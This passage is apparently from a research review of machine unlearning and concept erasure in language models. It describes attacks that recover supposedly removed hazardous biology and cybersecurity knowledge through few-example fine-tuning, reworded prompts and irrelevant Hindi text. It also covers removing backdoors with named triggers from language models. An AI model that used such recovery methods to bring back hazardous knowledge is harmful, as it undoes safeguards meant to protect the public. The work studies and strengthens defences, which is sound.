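The original model gets the same training as the unlearned one, so both benefit from practice with the question format. Suppose the original then scores 70% on V, and the unlearned model scored 25% before the attack and 63% after it. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90%. However, a model that guessed among four options would score 25%, so even perfect removal would give a recovery rate of about 36%. Subtracting this chance score from both results gives (63 − 25)/(70 − 25), which means the attack recovered 84% of the lost accuracy.

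On all three sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The accuracies have a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points, and the researchers reported the best of several learning rates and training lengths, which slightly favours the attack, but neither could raise a low recovery rate to 88%. On Years, even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, the attack still recovered much of the accuracy on the dates. The need to protect other abilities was therefore not the reason the knowledge remained.

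Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then carried out the unlearning in the second half, keeping the first half frozen so that the knowledge was certain to remain. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to block some birthdays and not others. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

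A low recovery rate is harder to interpret. If unlearning blocked access to each fact in a different part of the model, restoring access to T might not restore access to V. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because skills are hard to divide into independent facts.

### Facts taught by fine-tuning

For the birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays and trained it on T. Its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 35%, little better than the control. Gradient difference and random incorrect answer may therefore have removed most of the birthdays without adversarial training.

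That result doesn't carry over to knowledge from pretraining, which the same methods failed to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Tests on newly taught facts can therefore overstate how well a method works. Such tests are common. The popular benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), for example, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then make it unlearn a few of the authors.

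The birthday result was also sensitive to small flaws in the data. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and random incorrect answer.

### Benign relearning

An attacker may be able to recover forgotten knowledge without training the model on any of it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B-β on ten examples from the retain set for biology, which covers general biology and not the hazardous material. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The ten examples raised the RMU model from 29.9% to 61.6% and the NPO model from 29.5% to 52.7%.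 A third version, trained only to refuse such questions, rose from 27.9% to 57.0%. RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, even though RMU is meant to remove the knowledge and refusal training leaves it in place. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) had described the same effect, now called benign relearning, in which a model recovers the answers to test questions after training on harmless data that give no direct information about those questions. In one experiment, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. The obvious explanation is that the training data share a topic with the unlearned text, and a benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm this. Text about Harry Potter restored more of the unlearned knowledge than text about wizards in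 general, which restored more than meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the three collections differed in size. BLUR's tests trained the model on each collection for one pass, so the larger ones updated its weights more times. When the researchers used the same number of training steps for each collection and took the best result during training as the score, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, the filler restored about as much as text about the books did. The score measured how much wording the answers shared with the original model's, so some of the increase may reflect restored fluency rather than correct facts.

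To separate topic from form, the researchers made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One set for relearning contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

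For example, "born in 1965" and "born in 1936" differ by two edits in twelve characters, so their similarity is 0.83. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

The questions with a similar form consistently restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the first set restored names, while many updates on the second restored none. The questions about the same authors often contained the forgotten names and the more effective set did not, so the attack cannot have worked by teaching the model those names. This is strong evidence that the names were still in the model.

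According to Yoon, Hong and colleagues, training on a sentence with the same form as a forgotten answer changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the answer itself. They therefore paraphrased the forget set into many different forms before unlearning. The model forgot faster, kept more of its other abilities and resisted benign relearning. How easily knowledge is recovered evidently depends partly on how narrow a range of sentences the unlearning covered. But resistance to this one attack doesn't show whether more varied unlearning removed the knowledge or only blocked more routes to it.

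### Recovery through prompts alone

Someone who can only send questions to a model can still try to recover forgotten knowledge by rewording them. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* and summarised the study in a November 2026 Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about all 200 TOFU authors, applied four unlearning methods, and attacked the resulting models with eight styles of prompt, including role play, appeals to authority and requests to complete a text. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success.

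Before the attacks, the researchers calculated each model's forget quality, which compares its behaviour on the forgotten authors with that of a model trained only on the other authors. A value near 1 means the comparison found almost no difference. AltPO, the only new method here, penalises the true answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

| Method | Forget quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
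| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

The attacks worked nearly as well on the unlearned models as on the model without unlearning. Even prompts that just asked for the full factual answer succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. High forget quality therefore did not guarantee that the knowledge had even been suppressed. One reason may be the small sample. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, and the models in the table had been trained to forget only two authors, with 40 questions in total. A test that small can easily miss a real difference.

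The success rates probably include some errors, since the judge's verdict was right for seven of the ten responses that a person checked. The judge gave a score of 0.74 to a response that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Its scores correlated closely (0.92) with a measure of shared wording, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a wrong answer with the same sentence pattern as the correct one also shares most of its wording.

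Some correct answers were also easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues illustrate recovery with the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City, as the surname suggests. Other responses could not have been guesses. The NPO model reproduced, almost word for word, a long sentence from the training data about how one author's style drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. At least some of the supposedly forgotten material was therefore still in the weights, but the table doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

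Repeated attempts can also inflate success rates. *REBEL* (2026), which introduced the attack, reports success rates of up to 93% on WMDP's biology questions for models that scored near chance on ordinary prompts. If a search continues until a judge with the correct answer approves a response, a model that picks at random among four options will succeed within nine attempts 92% of the time. Measuring how much of the 93% was luck would require running the same search on a model that never learned the material. Guessing matters less for open questions about fictional authors, where *REBEL* recovered 60% of the answers from a SimNPO model but only 8% from one trained with gradient difference.

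Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) also found differences between methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested eight methods on the biology questions, using prompts that rephrased the question, translated it or added irrelevant text. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) had reduced accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but adding irrelevant text in Hindi brought it back to 57.3%. The added text contained no biology and was the same for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers, and ELM had evidently left most of the knowledge in place.

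None of the prompts had a comparable effect on the other seven methods. Three of these, including RMU, roughly preserved the model's general abilities. The other four, including gradient difference and TAR, reduced those abilities, so the resulting models may have resisted the prompts partly because they had become worse at answering questions in general.

Jang and colleagues describe RMU's removal of knowledge as robust, but Łucki and colleagues restored almost all of an RMU model's accuracy by fine-tuning it on ten examples of general biology. A model can therefore withstand a range of prompts and still contain the knowledge. RMU also leaked the most knowledge of any method in the study by Gupta and colleagues, which used a different model, facts and prompts, so resistance to prompts in one setting is a poor guide to resistance in another.

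### When the attack teaches the answer

A model can relearn something quickly without having retained it. A Spanish speaker who has never studied Portuguese learns it faster than most people do. Similarly, a model with a good grasp of biology could quickly learn dangerous biology it had never encountered. This is why Deeb and Roger object to reporting relearning times without a baseline.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy on questions about facts it never learned. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors, and its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had never learned anything about these people, and facts about one author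 don't determine facts about another. The questions must have shared some pattern that helped the model pick the right answers, perhaps in how the wrong options were written. A relearning attack using the same questions would have produced the same rise, and researchers could have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues estimate that a list of correct answers for 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions would take

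1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

while a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

So the string was long enough to contain the answers, but it may not have contained them. The search used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. However, it also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original's, so information about other answers could in principle have reached the string from the original model.

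To test whether a string can raise accuracy without recovering forgotten knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then searched for a string that worked well on that model. When they put the string in front of the same questions for the original Llama, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers from one model to the other, or it may just have made a small model better at multiple-choice questions. In either case, the original Llama had no unlearning to undo, so a 14-point rise after an attack does not by itself prove that unlearning failed.

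How much knowledge appears to be recovered also depends on the answer format. With the string found by the search, the model was 53.9% accurate when it chose a letter but only 26.3% accurate when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning attacks on NPO models likewise restored the choice of the correct letter more than the probability of the correct text. Shone and Dunlap found the reverse in many of their cybersecurity models, which ranked the correct answer first once the letters were removed. Testing in a single format therefore can't reliably show that knowledge is lost.

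### Controls

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a never-trained model. Let a be accuracy after the attack, with subscripts u for the unlearned model, o for the original and n for the never-trained one. The share of the knowledge that the attack recovered, beyond what it would have taught anyway, is then

(a_u − a_n) / (a_o − a_n).

In the earlier example, the unlearned model reached 63% and the original 70%, a recovery rate of 90%. If a never-trained model reached 30% after the same attack, the share would be (63 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 83%. If it reached 60%, the share would be (63 − 60)/(70 − 60), or 30%. The comparison is fair only if the never-trained model has the same related skills as the unlearned one. A model without any knowledge of biology would learn dangerous biology slowly, which would make any unlearned model appear to have retained the knowledge.

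*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) uses this control for image classifiers that have unlearned one class of object. It reports how much each classifier recovers and how far that exceeds the recovery of a matching classifier retrained without the class. High recovery with little excess is attributed to the class being easy to learn. In one set of tests, two unlearning methods, Bad Teacher and DELETE, had the highest recovery and also a clear excess, so their classifiers had kept some information about the class. Kodama and colleagues used the same kind of control for their logical formulas.

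For language models, *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares an unlearned model's loss on the facts with the loss expected of a model that never learned them. On the phrasings used in unlearning, many models matched a retrained model well enough to pass. On new paraphrases of the same facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which makes the correct text about 17 times as probable. The test requires no fine-tuning, so the models could not have learned the facts from it. Methods that work by changing a loss, including gradient ascent and NPO, mostly suppressed only the phrasings used in unlearning, and 77% to 87% of the models they produced failed the test with paraphrases. Methods that edit the weights more directly made models forget the facts across phrasings but did more damage to other knowledge.

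Where a never-trained model is unavailable, the next best option is an attack that contains no relevant information. The Hindi text that restored ELM's answers contains none, and neither do the questions about other authors' names, because nobody could work out an unfamiliar author's full name from them. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit how much information an attack may add and report the limit. Comparisons between unlearning methods also need to account for accuracy before the attack, because a method that lowers accuracy less leaves less to recover. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared models with almost the same accuracy before the attack, and unlearning that targeted minor components was still harder to reverse.

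Several of the best-known results lack a comparison with a model that was never trained on the forgotten material. Łucki and colleagues rely on the small overlap between their fine-tuning data and the test questions. Ten examples could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so the RMU model must have kept most of what it needed to answer them. But part of what it kept may have been general biology that RMU had also disrupted, and a model without the hazardous knowledge might have used that biology to answer some of the questions. Gupta and colleagues used a model trained without the forgotten authors to calculate forget quality. Running their attacks on that model would have shown how often the judge rewarded guesses, but they did not report doing so.

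Deeb and Roger ran the control only on the birthdays dataset. A matching control for the other three would require a version of Llama 3 pretrained without those facts. Shared patterns in the questions could therefore account for some of the recovery there, most plausibly on MMLU and WMDP, where a model can sometimes rule out options by reasoning. They are a poor explanation for Years, because knowing the date of one event helps little with the date of another. The evidence that ordinary unlearning leaves pretrained knowledge in place is strong, but the 88% figure does not precisely measure how much remains.

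When a test uses invented facts, any model that predates them can serve as the control, but researchers have to teach the facts by fine-tuning, which seems to make them easier to remove. Facts learned in pretraining are a more realistic test, but the control then requires pretraining a second model without those facts, as Lee and colleagues did on a small scale.

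## Training against a classifier that reads the representation

Most of the unlearning methods described so far face an attacker only after training. In the oldest form of adversarial training used for removal, the attacker is a classifier that reads the network's internal representation, as a probe does, and predicts an attribute of the input, such as the gender of a text's author. The rest of the network learns to make this classifier fail. Researchers call the goal concept erasure, and much of the work on it concerns fairness. For example, a system that screens job applications should not take the applicant's race into account.

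### Gradient reversal

The usual training method comes from a different problem. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, wanted classifiers trained on one kind of data, such as computer-generated images, to work on another kind, such as photographs, for which they had no labels. Their network has three parts. An encoder turns the input into a representation h, a task classifier predicts the label from h, and an adversary predicts from h which kind of data the input belongs to. If L_task and L_adv are the losses of the two classifiers, training looks for a saddle point of

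E = L_task − λ·L_adv

where the encoder and the task classifier minimize E and the adversary maximizes it. The constant λ sets how much the encoder gives up on the task to defeat the adversary.

Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes h, and both classifiers make their predictions from it.
2. The task classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers L_task, and the adversary's in the direction that lowers L_adv.
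3. The encoder's weights θ change by −μ·(∂L_task/∂θ − λ·∂L_adv/∂θ), where μ is the step size.

Ordinary training software would add the two gradients in the last step, so the encoder would learn to help the adversary. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes h on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. Suppose raising one activation would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3. With λ = 1, the net benefit of raising the activation is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so training raises it. With λ = 2, the net benefit is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so training lowers it.

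Ganin and colleagues needed accurate predictions on the new data, so a faint trace of an image's origin in h did no harm as long as the predictions were accurate. Erasure is a stricter goal because it fails if another classifier can detect any trace.

### A fresh classifier

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether gradient reversal meets this goal. Their encoder was a small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. They trained it on tweets to predict either the sentiment of the removed emojis (positive or negative) or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes to erase were race, gender and age. For race, they used about 166,000 tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, with the dialect serving as a proxy for the author's race. For gender and age, they used about 160,000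 tweets by 436 users. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

After training, they froze the encoder, discarded the adversary and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same representations. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the new classifier reached 56.0%. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in each experiment.

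| Task | Attribute | No adversary | One adversary | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | not reported |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance accuracy for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of it for gender. The test used 10,000 tweets, so sampling error would rarely change a result by more than one percentage point. Even 56% accuracy on single tweets could help someone who has many tweets by the same author. With 101 tweets, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time if the errors were independent.

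To check whether the encoder leaked only on new tweets, Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh classifiers on 90% of its training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder leaked even on tweets where training had made the adversary fail.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, returned to the mention task in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They found that the fresh classifier did poorly on new samples of the same kind and on new kinds of text, so it may have learned quirks of the original sample. For gender and age, the sample had a small number of users. If the same people wrote both training and test tweets, the classifier could have recognised their individual habits. This objection is weaker for sentiment and race, where Elazar and Goldberg had also used 166,000 tweets left out of the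 adversarial training. The fresh classifier was right on 59.7% of those, more than on the original test set.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

When an attribute has two equally common values, it carries one bit of information. The amount that h reveals about it is one bit minus the lowest loss, in bits, that any classifier could achieve. A particular adversary's loss can be higher than that minimum, so

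information in h about the attribute ≥ 1 − L_adv.

An adversary that has learned just to guess has a loss of one bit, so the inequality shows only that the information is at least zero. *RESFL* (2025), on privacy in machine learning, states that an adversary's loss measures the remaining information when the adversary can represent any function and has reached its optimum.

Limited capacity can't explain Elazar and Goldberg's result, because the fresh classifier had the same design as the adversary. The optimum is a more likely problem, since the adversary is always chasing an encoder that changes at every step. A toy example shows how far this can go. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number h = a·z, where z is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the adversary predicts the group from the sign of w·h. With λ = 1, no main task and infinitely small steps, the usual classification loss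 gives

dw/dt = s·a and da/dt = −s·w

where s is the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong group. It follows that a² + w² never changes, so the two weights circle around zero forever. If they start at a = 0.5 and w = 0, the adversary alternates between being always right and always wrong, and is right about 52% of the time overall. A fresh classifier trained on the frozen encoder would be right every time, unless training happened to stop at an instant when a = 0.

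Real training is less regular, and the moving target may be only part of the explanation. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start over the encoder, but neither worked better than their other changes. They also suspected that the leak came from rare words, whose representations receive few updates during training. The tweets that fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which they did no better than chance. But when the researchers combined parts of an encoder that leaked more with parts of one that leaked less, most of the leak came from the recurrent part, not from the stored word representations.

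Stronger adversaries reduced leakage, but not reliably. Larger ones reduced it for gender and age but not for race in the sentiment task. A higher λ also reduced it in some cases, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing. Using five adversaries with different starting weights reduced leakage in all three experiments where the researchers tried it, but with ten the model could no longer learn the main task. In a harder version, where 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group, enlarging the adversary increased leakage. The fresh classifier reached 60.6% after training against the standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% after training against larger ones.

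Some leakage may be unavoidable when the attribute is correlated with the task. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) explains that removing all information about the attribute then conflicts with predicting the label. If 80% of positive tweets come from one group, a classifier that can read the sentiment from h can guess the group of a positive tweet with 80% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg excluded this effect by training and testing the fresh classifier on balanced data.

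### Iterative nullspace projection

Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and edits its output. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the direction that classifier uses. This is the same subtraction that brought back answers in some unlearned models. The classifier can then no longer tell the examples apart, but another linear classifier may still predict the attribute from a different direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The encoder never trains against the classifiers, so the two don't have to keep adjusting to each other.

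The first test used GloVe, a collection of word vectors that predates large language models. A linear classifier could at first perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the association for 85.0% of the words. A support vector machine, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance on the same vectors, so even when a nonlinear classifier fails, that is weak evidence that the information has been removed.

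Repeated projection can also delete useful information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe puts some weight on features other than the concept, even in a setup designed to prevent this, so deleting the probe's direction damages those features too. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection, which removes the direction between the average vectors of the two groups, and obtained protection comparable to that of 35 rounds of repeated projection.

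### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved why one projection can be enough. Linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute, which is equivalent to every component of the representation having zero covariance with the attribute.

If all groups have the same average representation, a linear predictor trained with a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess. This is because the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average prediction, and a linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction for the average representation, which is the same for every group. If the averages differ, logistic regression can use the difference to do better than a constant guess.

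LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the averages while moving the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups, let c be the vector of covariances between the representation and the attribute, m the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix of the representation. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

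A two-dimensional example from the paper has four equally common points. Group 1 consists of (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and group −1 of (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives the group exactly. Here m = (0, 0), c = (0, 1), and Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the fraction in the formula equals x₂ − x₁ and LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁). One point from each group lands on (1, 1) and the other lands on (−1, −1), so the new points contain no information about the group. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also have removed the group information, but it would have moved the points by a mean squared distance of 2 instead of 1.

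On BERT, a 2018 language model, LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender from short biographies to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was about 100 times faster than a competing method that trains against a linear adversary. Adversarial training is therefore unnecessary for removing information that linear predictors can use.

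This guarantee concerns the average convex loss, not the accuracy of every possible cutoff. Suppose an activation is always 0 for one group, while for the other it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, yet anyone can identify the group by checking whether the activation is 0. Even a simple cutoff at −0.5 is right 87.5% of the time if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can rank examples correctly more often than chance even when the group averages are equal. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might still be readable among nurses alone.

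### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open.

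Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replaced the trained adversary with a statistic called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n examples, it is estimated by

HSIC ≈ trace(K·C·L·C) / n²

where K contains the similarity of every pair of representations, L the similarity of their attributes, and C subtracts the averages. With suitable similarity measures and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the attribute are independent. It sums up what a whole family of smooth nonlinear functions could detect. The method therefore still has an opponent in the mathematical sense, but a formula calculates the opponent's success directly, so there is no second network to fall behind.

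On versions of BERT fine-tuned for three tasks, the best earlier methods left an attribute predictable at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. The comparison included adversarial training. Obliviator brought the most accurate of several nonlinear classifiers close to chance. However, the researchers kept erasing until those classifiers failed, so a different classifier might still succeed. *MANCE* (2026) points out that Obliviator may also return a representation with a different number of dimensions. The next layer of a language model could not use that representation without further changes.

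Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combined the same statistic with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction step receives the attribute separately, so the compressed representation doesn't need to contain it. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the compressed representation is fully independent of the attribute, the representation keeps everything else and no classifier can recover the attribute. Training is not guaranteed to meet either condition, and the proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of all the other information. On BERT, profession accuracy was 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%, roughly chance. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was between 56% and 61% at the same gender accuracy. On the newer Llama-3.2-1B, the reported profession accuracy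 was 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

Results on medical images are less encouraging. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tried to remove demographic information from a chest X-ray classifier. Before removal, the information could be read with a score of 0.961, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training against several adversaries lowered the score to between 0.521 and 0.771 in three configurations, and matching the groups' averages and covariances lowered it to between 0.650 and 0.853. These exploratory experiments used only one training seed, but they suggest that neither approach removes such information reliably.

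### Erased activations and unchanged weights

Perfectly erasing information from a representation doesn't necessarily remove it from the weights. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every layer in several language models to erase information about parts of speech. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. The model evidently relied on the erased information, but its weights were unchanged, so anyone who had them could run the model without the erasure step. Building the erasure into training might be more durable, though the paper leaves open whether a network would then learn to encode the information in a nonlinear form.

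Gradient reversal changes the encoder's weights, but only to make the attribute unreadable in h. Earlier layers may still compute it, as in the toy network, where the knowledge remained behind a closed gate.

An attribute of the input also differs from a fact stored in the model. Race varies between authors, so a classifier can learn to detect it by comparing their texts. The year the World Health Organization was founded is the same for every input, so the classifier has no groups to tell apart. A developer could instead train the classifier to detect whether a text is about a forbidden subject. If the encoder learned to defeat this classifier, later layers might no longer recognise questions on that subject, but they could still contain the answers.

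## Training against adversarial inputs and activations

One kind of adversary is a classifier that can detect information in a network's activations without changing how the network uses it. Another kind changes the input, or the activations partway through the network, to bring back a forgotten answer. The developer then trains the network to withhold the answer despite these changes.

### The inner and outer loops

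A language model can be split at one of its layers into two parts. The first, f, turns a text x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into probabilities for the next word. The adversary adds a vector δ to the activations, so the output becomes g(f(x) + δ). As in adversarial training for image classifiers, an inner loop searches for the worst change, which here is the δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the forbidden text most probable. An outer loop then trains the weights to make that text improbable even with δ added.

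Training on the retain set usually runs without the adversary, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour on other subjects. The developer has to choose ε, the layer and the number of inner steps. δ affects only the calculations after it, so the choice of layer determines which parts of the network the adversary can exploit.

An adversary that changes the input has the same aim but replaces words. This search is slower because words are discrete, so the adversary has to try many replacements. When it changes activations, which are continuous, it can use the gradient directly.

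### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies these loops to activations. In its untargeted form, the adversary looks for any δ that makes the model fail at the desired behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted form, in which the adversary steers the model toward a particular unwanted output. If y is the desired output and ỹ the unwanted one, the two loops are

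inner: min over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

outer: min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

They usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once, each with its own limit, and settled on four layers spaced evenly through the network. In a test on jailbreaks, training that included LAT took 9 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while a method that searched for adversarial words took 6,558 times as much. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against most jailbreaks but much worse against two kinds.

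For unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues added the adversary to two methods and applied them to Zephyr-7B-β. The forget sets were the biology and cybersecurity documents that accompany WMDP. The first method was a modified gradient ascent. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the next word of a forget text when δ is in place. The adversary minimizes −log p, and the model minimizes −log(1 − p) together with its ordinary loss on retain texts.

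The gradient of −log(1 − p) pushes the word's score down with strength p. This push weakens as the word becomes less likely, unlike the push in plain gradient ascent. When p falls to 1%, the push is only 0.01, so training nearly stops even if the weights still hold the knowledge. An adversary that raises p back to 60% also raises the push to 0.6, so training continues as long as the adversary can recover the text.

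In the second method, RMU, the adversary changes the activations just before the layer that RMU disturbs, again to make the forget text predictable. The RMU loss then pulls that layer's activations toward the usual random target despite the perturbation δ. The retain term is unchanged and has no adversary.

To test the results, the researchers took two examples from the forget set, fine-tuned each model on them up to 20 times, and recorded the best score at three checkpoints. The table gives WMDP accuracy after this attack and pre-attack accuracy on AGIEval, a general benchmark of exam questions. The original model's scores, included for comparison, were measured without an attack.

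| Method | AGIEval | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 30.2% | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 32.1% | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 35.8% | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 33.7% | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Without LAT, the attack closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 59.9% with LAT. All four comparisons in the table favour LAT, but each method had only three runs, and none of the differences reaches two standard errors.

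The smaller percentage also partly reflects a lower starting point. Before the attack, gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on biology to 37.4%, and gradient ascent with LAT had reduced it to 26.9%. Fine-tuning on the two documents restored 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 points with it. For RMU on cybersecurity, it restored 6.6 points in both cases. LAT made the models show less of the knowledge, but in these two comparisons fine-tuning restored at least as much of it as without LAT. Two documents contain too little information to account for this, so much of the restored knowledge had probably still been in the weights.

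LAT did better against prompts. When the prompt included summaries of the Harry Potter books, models that had unlearned the books had a familiarity score of 11.6% without LAT and 3.9% with it, compared with 57.5% for the original model. General accuracy on MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five models that gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. They assumed that the developer did not know the trigger and had only a rough idea of the harmful behaviour. Ordinary preference training taught the models to favour harmless answers over harmful ones. With LAT, an adversary changed the activations in four layers to push the model towards the harmful answer, and the model learned to favour the harmless one anyway. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives average scores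 for three of the five triggers.

| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With LAT | With LAT, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

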